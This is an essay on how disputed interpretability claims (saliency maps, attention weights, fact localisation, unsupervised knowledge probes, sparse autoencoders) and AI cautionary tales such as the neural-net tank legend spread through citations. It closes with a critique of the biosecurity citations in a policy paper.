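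Nobody seems to have measured what share of citations are uncritical for any of the five claims below. Reviews of medical imaging count how often researchers use saliency maps, but not how many of those researchers believe the claims made about the maps. Most of the other evidence comes from individual passages in citing papers, as it did for emergent abilities.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, it is natural to conclude that the network relied on the bird. The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps are noisy, and researchers have developed many alternatives:

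- Guided Backprop discards negative values while computing the gradient, which gives a sharper picture.
- Grad-CAM works from the network's last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of position, and gives a coarse heatmap.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from blank to the full picture, then multiplies the result by the pixel values.

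In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting next to the output and working back through the network. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. Smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing gave the same result.

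"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a test on networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the labels of more than 95% of the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. Their Guided Backprop maps differed somewhat from those of networks trained on the true labels, but still highlighted most of each digit, so someone could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

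Integrated Gradients had a mixed result, because multiplying by the pixel values copies the picture into the map. Here is an invented example with four pixels, two of them black background (0) and two white (1):

| | Gradient | Pixel values × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2, −1, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 3, 1 |
| Random network | 1, 3, −2, −1 | 0, 0, −2, −1 |

Both products highlight the white pixels, although the gradients have little in common. In the real experiment, a bird's outline remained visible after several steps of randomization. The new maps still resembled the original when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, but when they included the signs, the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. They also found that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture, produces images much like some saliency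 maps without using a model.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the sanity checks and found a similar pattern. Every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomization.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had distorted the original test. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a correct map for a random network might too, because a random network still responds to shapes. The two maps can therefore match even if the method works correctly.

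Their solution was to compare the maps across several tasks. For an image *x*, the effect of training on the map is

Λ(*x*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [*S*(*x*; *M*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)] × Pr(*t* | *x*)

where *S*(*x*; *M*) is the map for model *M*, *M*<sub>*t*</sub> is a network trained on task *t*, *M*′ is a random network, and Pr(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the image came from task *t*. The 2018 test amounts to using only the ordinary task. For Guided Backprop and a handwritten digit, that difference is close to zero. Yona and Greenfeld added a task in which the network had to detect whether the bottom half of the digit was missing, and the difference became obvious.

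In another experiment, they combined two photographs into one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. For the trained network, Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso, while the maps for a random network highlighted both objects. They compared example maps by eye, the kind of judgement the 2018 paper had warned about, but they knew what a correct map should look like because they had designed the task.

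The claim that Guided Backprop maps are independent of the model is therefore contested. Guided Backprop still fails the test on ordinary images, and Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method that ignores the model can't explain it. They worry that the test is too easy to pass, because both methods pass their version of it. The refuted claim is the intuitive one that if a map highlights the right object, the network used that object.

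### Saliency maps in medical imaging

Medical researchers still use saliency maps, but mostly Grad-CAM, which passed the 2018 test. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 47 of 127 studies classifying photographs of possible oral cancers described at least one explanation method. Of the 127, 31 used Grad-CAM and only three reported using other saliency maps. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanation methods in 40 of 213 studies, and Grad-CAM was again among the most common. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) cites a 2021 review that recorded 23 uses of Grad-CAM and a close relative in brain imaging more broadly.

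These counts don't show whether medical researchers ignored the critique or read it and chose Grad-CAM because of it. A better measure would be how many studies checked their maps. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) comes closest to measuring this. It searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128 (0.7%) had evaluated their explanations with people. It didn't count randomization tests, which don't need people.

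Passing a randomization test also doesn't show that a map marks the right part of an image. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares seven methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM did best, but the maps from all seven differed significantly from what human experts had marked. The maps may have been wrong, or they may have correctly shown that the networks were relying on something the experts wouldn't.

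Two medical papers reported that their maps passed the 2018 test, but they drew different conclusions from this. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomized three networks, found that the Grad-CAM maps changed, and concluded that the maps were reliable. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* called a pass "a weak guarantee" and noted that other researchers had questioned whether the test is sufficient. It did not claim that its maps located the disease, because no vet had examined them.

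The cattle study also shows that the test can still detect a faulty method. A map can't be explaining a prediction if it stays the same when the prediction changes. Randomizing the last block of a network changed the predicted disease in between a third and two-thirds of images, but the maps from one method, LeGrad, barely changed, with correlations above 0.93.

Other authors cite only part of the dispute:

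- *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, repeats the 2018 finding that Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM are independent of the model's parameters. Its description of the test doesn't mention the 2021 objection. Here, it is the rebuttal that someone has cited uncritically.
- *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explainable computer vision, tells readers that saliency maps increase transparency and reliability in clinical use. A few paragraphs later, it says that their reliability remains limited.
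- *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* presents Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM as steps in the development of saliency maps, with no warning at that point that they had failed a test. It may count as a historical citation, since it describes how the methods work without vouching for them.

### Attention weights

Many language models use attention, which gives each word a weight and combines the words' internal representations in proportion to those weights. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like an explanation of the model's output. If a model classifies a film review as negative and puts most of the weight on "dreadful", that word seems to be the reason.

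Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on a variety of language tasks. The weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and very different sets of weights could lead to equivalent predictions. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention largely fails to provide meaningful explanations.

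Different weights can give the same prediction because a word's representation also contains information about its neighbours. In a review that calls a film "not good", a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, may encode the negative opinion in its representations of both words. Moving the weight from "not" to "good" would then leave the prediction unchanged but give anyone reading the weights a completely different explanation.

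Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation has to be the only account that fits the prediction, finding a second one is a serious problem. If it only has to be one reasonable account, then it isn't. They proposed four checks:

- Give every word equal weight. If the model performs just as well, the task doesn't need attention and can't show whether attention explains anything.
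- Train the model several times from different random starting points, to find out how much the weights vary anyway.
- Freeze the weights from one model and use them in a simpler diagnostic model, to find out whether they contain useful information about which words matter.
- Train a complete model to produce misleading weights, instead of altering the weights for one prediction at a time.

Misleading weights existed in some cases, but they performed poorly in the diagnostic model. The weights a model learns therefore seem to contain information that the misleading weights lack. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded only that the earlier work had not shown that attention is useless for explanation.

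Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tried to avoid part of the disagreement by choosing only tasks where attention correlates well with gradient-based importance. They measured how much the explanations increased people's trust in a model and reliance on it, and concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. But trust and reliance are a different standard from the one in the 2019 papers, because people may trust a false explanation, and an accurate one may give them good reason not to trust the model.

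The claim that attention weights explain predictions is therefore contested, and surveys have presented it that way. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes both 2019 papers and advises extreme caution, but adds that the weights can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong data. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon".

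Attention maps are also used in medical imaging, though the oral cancer review found them in only five of its 127 studies. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* presents attention maps alongside two other methods as evidence that its model is clinically plausible. *Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, a study of shoulder injuries, uses them without relying on the disputed claim, treating them only as qualitative checks and saying that they don't prove the model reasons like a radiologist.

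Neither medical study necessarily conflicts with the 2019 critique, which tested language models. Image models can use attention differently, so someone would have to repeat the tests on them to find out whether the critique applies.

### Where a model stores a fact

A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" must have that fact somewhere in its weights. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) traced such facts to the MLPs in the model's middle layers. MLPs are the parts of the model that process each word position separately.

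Researchers using causal tracing first add noise to the model's representation of "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer outputs "Paris" when asked where the tower is. They then restore the original values at one place in the network at a time. If restoring a particular layer brings back "Paris", that layer seems important for recalling the fact. An obvious next step is to change that layer's weights so that the model outputs "Rome" instead.

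Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that they could change a stored fact by editing layers other than the ones where tracing had located it. The tracing results also did not help predict which MLP layer would work best for replacing a fact with a new one.

They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. For one of these, the tracing results had some relationship to the edit's success, but which layer they edited predicted success far better. Some layers are apparently easier to edit than others, regardless of where tracing locates the fact.

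Changing a language model's answer by editing one layer doesn't prove that the original fact was stored in that layer. In simplified terms, each layer adds something to a running total, and the final total determines the answer. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 points to "Paris", and no other layer affects the choice between "Paris" and "Rome". Editing layer 15 to add 5 points to "Rome" will change the answer, although the original fact is still in layer 10.

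This evidence refutes the assumption that tracing shows where to edit a model to replace a fact. It does not settle whether the middle layers store facts, because tracing may correctly identify where a model recalls a fact even if other layers can override it. The editing technique can also work even if the explanation that motivated it is wrong, much as Doc2Vec works even if its disputed accuracy figure is wrong.

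Later papers can cite Meng and colleagues for their technique without repeating their claim about where facts are stored. For example, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites them among studies that changed a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) cites both Meng and Hase, so its readers can find the dispute.

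### Finding knowledge without labels

A model may output a false statement even though its activations contain the correct answer. Researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the activations, but they normally need examples with known answers, which they don't have for questions that people can't answer.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without known answers, called contrast-consistent search. They write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both. A probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub>. Since exactly one version should be true, the probabilities should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training minimizes

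loss = (*p*<sub>yes</sub> + *p*<sub>no</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup> + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The second term penalizes a probe that always answers 0.5, which would be perfectly consistent but useless, by giving it a loss of 0.25.

The hope was that a probe trained this way would find the model's knowledge, because truth is consistent in this sense. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary other features are consistent too. In the following example, one probe tracks the correct answer, while the other says "Yes" whenever the question mentions an animal:

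| Question | Truth probe: *p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub> | Animal probe: *p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Is a whale a mammal? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is a whale a fish? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is seven a prime number? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on all three questions, even though the animal probe gets two wrong, because nothing in the loss favours true answers.

The proof doesn't show that a real probe would learn the animal feature, since that depends on which features are easy to read from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, and found settings where the probes predicted some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They hypothesize that future methods will have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

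The claim that consistency alone can identify a model's knowledge has been refuted. A probe can still find the truth when truth is the most prominent feature, but confirming this requires questions with known answers, which the method was meant to avoid.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) is an aware citation that builds on the original method. It explains that Burns and colleagues adjust the activations to remove the most obvious difference between the two versions of a question, which is whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". It says the method implicitly assumes that the next most prominent feature is knowledge, accepts the objection that it needn't be, and changes the adjustment to try to remove more distractions. A citation count would include it as one more paper using contrast-consistent search.

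### Sparse autoencoders and a model's own features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or pattern across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates each activation vector **x** as a sum

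**x** ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*m*</sub>**d**<sub>*m*</sub>

where the **d**s are learned directions and nearly all the *z*s are zero. There may be tens of thousands of directions, with only a hundred or so active at once. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and a separate group, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), reported that SAE features were much easier to understand than neurons. Some responded to Arabic text, for example, or to DNA sequences.

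People have concluded from this work that SAE features make sense to humans. They have also drawn the much stronger conclusion that these are the features the model itself uses.

Heap and colleagues applied a test like the one for saliency maps to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described what each feature responded to, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted the feature's activity. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. In a control where every word received a new random representation each time it appeared, the scores fell to roughly chance.

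The control suggests an explanation. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find features that respond to one particular word, and these are very easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which did not happen in the random models. So training does produce richer features, but the score doesn't measure the difference.

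The paper's original title was "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The current title identifies the metrics as the problem, but some later papers still cite the paper under its original title.

### Can SAEs beat simpler tools?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The tests included cases with little data, unbalanced data or incorrect labels, where the researchers expected SAEs to help. SAE probes sometimes beat the simpler methods on individual tasks, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve results.

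Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from different sources for testing, some disguised in ways absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, was nearly perfect on the new prompts. A probe using one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training, but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

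A linear probe did worse on the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of the activations than on the original activations, so the SAE had apparently lost relevant information. But SAE features did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, which a probe could have exploited. They thought they could have found this without an SAE, given more time.

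Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected on LessWrong that such experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the large gap between the SAE probes and the linear ones still counted against SAEs, because it implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept that is close to "harmful intent" but not identical, in which case an SAE that found this concept correctly would still perform worse than a probe trained on human labels. Smith and colleagues had also acknowledged that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

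Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defended SAEs more broadly in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They pointed out that in the negative studies, researchers had chosen a concept in advance and used an SAE to detect it or make a model express it. Many other tools can do that, and an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from. In the more successful studies, researchers used SAEs to find out which concepts were present, for example to learn what makes people click on headlines or what a language model represents while adding numbers.

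This defends using SAEs to suggest hypotheses, but not the stronger claim that language models use the features SAEs find. A feature could suggest a good hypothesis about headlines even if the model never uses it.

### Random baselines for SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover the true features of artificial data, where those features were known. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features. When all the true features were equally common, one kind (TopK) recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, including one that found only three of the 3,200, even though they explained about 67% of the variance in the data.

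In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other SAEs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well without finding the directions that produced it. The artificial features were independent, unlike those in a real model, but the researchers expect that correlations would make the task harder.

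They then turned to real activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B and trained SAEs with one part fixed at, or near, its random starting values. The figures below come from two common designs, one for each column:

| Kind of SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
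| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The causal editing test changes one attribute in a model's representation of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other attributes, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

Korznikov and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true mainly of the version whose directions stay near their starting point. The fully random directions did clearly worse on both tests in the table. The version that stays near its starting point still has considerable freedom to learn. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their initial values, but since 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 1, a direction of length 1 can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to its start.

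Other scores differed less between the SAEs. Automatic descriptions were 90% accurate for features of a fully trained SAE and 88% for features kept near their random start. In a test that classifies texts using a single feature, an SAE with fully random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

The scores also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. On two of them, scores could fall as an SAE received more training. Repeating the single-feature classification test on the same SAE gave different results, so a difference between two single runs means little unless it is at least about 0.035. The causal editing score was far more stable, so the gap between trained and fully random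 directions is unlikely to be noise.

Because the tests are unreliable, a high score doesn't establish that an SAE has found the model's features, and a similar score for a random baseline doesn't establish that the trained SAE found nothing. Korznikov and colleagues accept this, and describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

Random baselines have refuted the claim that high scores on the usual tests show that an SAE has recovered a model's own features, and no one seems to have published a rebuttal. Researchers still disagree about how many of the features are real. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features, which would be odd if each had found the model's own. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of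 the useful information. Those that don't recur matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but as a group they cover a similar part of the activation space in each run.

Recent citations of the original claim can be difficult to classify. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports as established that SAEs recover features with a single meaning. It mentions one objection, that different training runs give different features, but its summary of earlier work omits the random baselines. That omission could reflect either unawareness of the second objection or a lack of concern about it. The paper's main experiments don't settle the matter, since they keep the SAE fixed and measure how its features change when the language model is compressed.

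*TRAIL-UKB* (November 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study a model of patients' disease histories, with random features as a baseline. The SAE left 0.2% of the variance unexplained, against 67% for the random features, and simple rules described its features much better (a median score of 0.70 against 0.22). A simpler method, applying a threshold to the model's own activations, scored 0.75 on the rules but left 81% of the variance unexplained. The paper recommends the SAE for its combination of accuracy and readable features. Its comparisons can support that recommendation even if the SAE did not find the features the model uses.

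## Following AI safety claims back through their citations

Critics of saliency maps and sparse autoencoders could repeat the experiments they doubted. Other claims in AI safety reach most readers through a chain of references, and it isn't obvious whether the chain ends in an experiment. To find out, someone has to open every source cited for the claim, check its evidence, and do the same with the sources it cites, until they find data or run out of references.

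### How one claim spread through 242 papers

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Greenberg traced the claim that muscle fibres in people with inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid and that this protein damages the fibres. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations about it among those papers. He classed 636 of these as supportive, 21 as critical and 18 as neutral.

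The evidence was much more evenly divided. Of ten papers with relevant data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six. In three of the neglected papers, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, which suggests that authors passed over papers because of their findings rather than who reported them.

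Many authors may never have seen the critical data, because no review article mentioned it. Greenberg counted every route from paper to paper through supportive citations, and 63% of the routes passed through a single review. This figure somewhat exaggerates the review's influence, because one citation can belong to many routes. If 50 papers cite a review that cites four papers, those 54 citations create 200 routes.

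Authors also stated claims with more certainty as the claims spread. In 27 papers, authors wrote that the protein builds up before other damage appears. Some presented this as a hypothesis and others as a fact, and together they cited other papers for it 37 times. Some of the papers cited as proof had only proposed the idea, and nine of the 37 citations led to papers that didn't discuss the timing. Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals that discussed the protein and found similar distortions in eight.

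Greenberg ran no experiments on the protein, so his study explains how the belief spread, not whether it was true.

### What copied misprints reveal

Weak claims can spread partly because authors copy references from other papers without opening the originals. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in citations to estimate how common this is. Their main example was a famous physics paper with about 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in a four-digit number independently, so most of these authors must have copied the reference from someone else.

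Suppose that the 45 authors who introduced a misprint had read the paper and the 151 who repeated one hadn't. Then 45/196, or 23%, were readers. But people who copy a reference can also add a new misprint, so Simkin and Roychowdhury adjusted the estimate. With *D* different misprints, *T* misprints in total and *N* citations, the share of readers is

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 22%

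The first citations had few others to copy from, and correcting for this as well lowers the estimate to 17%. Their headline figure is about 20%. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) applied the adjusted formula to 12 well-known physics papers and got estimates from 11% to 58%.

An author can copy a reference and still read the work, an objection that set off a lively discussion of the first paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury answered that someone who has the original has little reason to copy its details from another source, but they conceded that their assumption "cannot be rigorously proved". The objection is probably stronger today, when people often read a paper as a file and get the reference from somewhere else. The estimate, which measures copying better than reading, can also count too many readers, because it includes anyone who checked the details in a reliable database.

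It also applies only to authors who came across the paper in someone else's reference list, as their follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, makes clear. The first author to cite a paper must have found it directly. In their model, the *n*th author has a 1/*n* chance of finding it directly, and otherwise consults the original with probability *R*. For a paper with ten citations and *R* = 20%, about 2.9 + 0.2 × 7.1 ≈ 4.3 of the ten citing authors would have read it. Copying is therefore mainly a problem for heavily cited papers. Someone who copies a reference from an older paper will also miss any rebuttal that has appeared since.

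### The neural network that learned the weather

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, told one of AI's best-known cautionary tales. In his version, the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon ran its own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

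The story is useful in AI safety because it describes a system that passes its tests after learning something its makers didn't intend. Yudkowsky also used it in chapters for two books, one of them on global catastrophic risks. He warned that he had never found an original source and that the story "might or might not be fact".

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, looked for the source and collected about twenty versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They disagree about almost everything:

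| Where someone told it | What the network had to do | What it learned instead |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy article, 1992 | Find tanks partly hidden in woods | Sunny days (tanks) or cloudy days (no tanks) |
| University lecture, 2002 | Tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in the 1991 Gulf War | Clear publicity photographs or blurry spy photographs |
| Computing textbook, 2003 | Find tanks hidden behind trees | Cloudy days (tanks) or sunny days (no tanks) |
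| Statistics guide, 2007 | Tell NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine or winter gloom |
| Talk by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, 2011 | Find camouflaged tanks in a forest | How someone had developed the film |
| Beginner's guide to AI, 2012 | Find tanks among sand dunes | Morning shadows or afternoon shadows |

One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the neural network.

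When people who tell the story cite a source, it is a fairly recent retelling, and the chain of citations soon ends. It often ends with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI, who told the story in a 1992 article with Stuart Dreyfus. They called it a "legend" and cited nothing. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman pointed out that Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same words in a book, also from 1992, but left out "the legend of". Greenberg had found the same change in the muscle disease papers, which began to state a guess as fact without any new evidence.

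Branwen did find a real project that resembles the story. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall built a system at Philco-Ford to recognize tanks in aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper reports no failure of this kind. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The system may not have been able to make the mistake, because the team used a processing step that removes a photograph's overall brightness.

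The story may have begun as a question from the audience. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky in 2013 that it came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that could detect tanks. He suggested that the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen thinks the talk was about Kanal and Randall's project, and that people who repeated the question gradually came to tell it as something that had happened.

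This is a plausible reconstruction, but Fredkin didn't name the speakers, and he was recalling a remark from half a century earlier. The classified reports could also contain something unexpected. The tank story is therefore unsupported and probably false, but nobody has ruled out such a failure.

The problem that the story illustrates certainly occurs. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that researchers call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a program that recognized horses partly by a copyright watermark, which had gone unnoticed in a very popular collection of test images. Branwen also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher whose team photographed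 insects in alcohol, one species at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the resulting classifier identified species by the bubbles.

At least eight of the versions of the tank story in Branwen's collection include a warning that it may be untrue, and one of their tellers added that this "doesn't really matter" because the story illustrates the problem so well. Branwen disagrees, because a myth can't show how common or serious the problem is, and he thinks this one exaggerates it. In a 2011 study he discusses, a program was trained to recognize cars in one collection of images, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 36% when it was tested on another. That is a large drop, but the program had still learned something about cars. A made-up failure also can't help someone who needs real cases to test a method of detecting such errors.

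The real examples can also change in the retelling. In one popular story, a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Branwen found that the researchers had trained that network badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) says that Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network that told cows from camels by the colour of the landscape, but they appear to have offered this only as a thought experiment.

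The AI Incident Database, a register of AI failures, also includes the tank story. Its *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* lists the story as Incident 29 and calls it "potentially apocryphal". Elsewhere, the database names the US government as the developer and gives the date as 20 September 2011, decades after the supposed event. A commenter in Branwen's collection called the story "probably apocryphal" on that same day. In 2022 the database tightened its definition of an incident and reclassified a group of entries that included this one.

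People kept telling the story after Branwen and Kaufman had investigated it. In a Slashdot (2021) discussion, one reader repeated the cloudy-day version and then the one about dogs and snow, and another replied with "another possibly not true story". Readers' comments are weak evidence of what researchers believe, but they suggest that people now repeat the doubts along with the story.

### The biosecurity citations in a policy paper

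In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The paper argued that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to release this way, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. Later that year, a LessWrong user called 1a3orn checked the paper's citations on this risk and reported the results in *Propaganda or Science*.

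1a3orn looked for evidence on two points. One was whether language models provide information that people couldn't easily get elsewhere. The other was whether a lack of information is what prevents people from making such weapons, since the main obstacle might be equipment, materials or practical skill. The citations fell into three groups:

- Background sources included papers on chemistry software built around GPT-4 and a statement from a biosecurity meeting. They contained little evidence about what a language model adds. For one program, human experts had supplied 17 specialized tools, so it was hard to tell how much the model itself contributed.
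- Company sources included a blog post by Anthropic and testimony to Congress by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. After biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, Anthropic judged that models without safeguards could help a malicious user more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small but growing. 1a3orn considered this the best evidence of the three groups, but Anthropic had not published the data behind it.
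- Research sources consisted of two papers. One contained no experiment and left open whether language models teach dangerous material better than search engines do. The other reported an exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about dangerous biology.

The student exercise had no control group, so it could show only how many students succeeded with a chatbot, not how many would have succeeded without one. Suppose that eight in ten students find a piece of information with a chatbot. If eight in ten would also find it with a search engine, the chatbot has added nothing, but if only two in ten would, it has made a large difference. Some of the paper's other sources also cited this exercise, so references that looked independent led back to it, much as the ones Greenberg traced led back through one review.

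While 1a3orn was writing, researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio released a second study, in which people with some training in biology questioned two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Again, nobody attempted the task with only a search engine.

One of the study's authors replied under 1a3orn's post. The author agreed that a control group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said that the team had considered one and decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not show that current open-weight models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but defended its main point, which was about future models. The author argued that language models can act as cheap expert tutors as well as repeat published information. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that such models will have almost no effect on ordinary biology research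 in the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

Some commenters said that practical work is the hard part, and that a tutor who can only talk is less help there. The SecureBio author replied that practical work is exactly where a beginner needs an expert to consult. The citations couldn't settle the disagreement because neither study had tested whether such a tutor helps with practical work.

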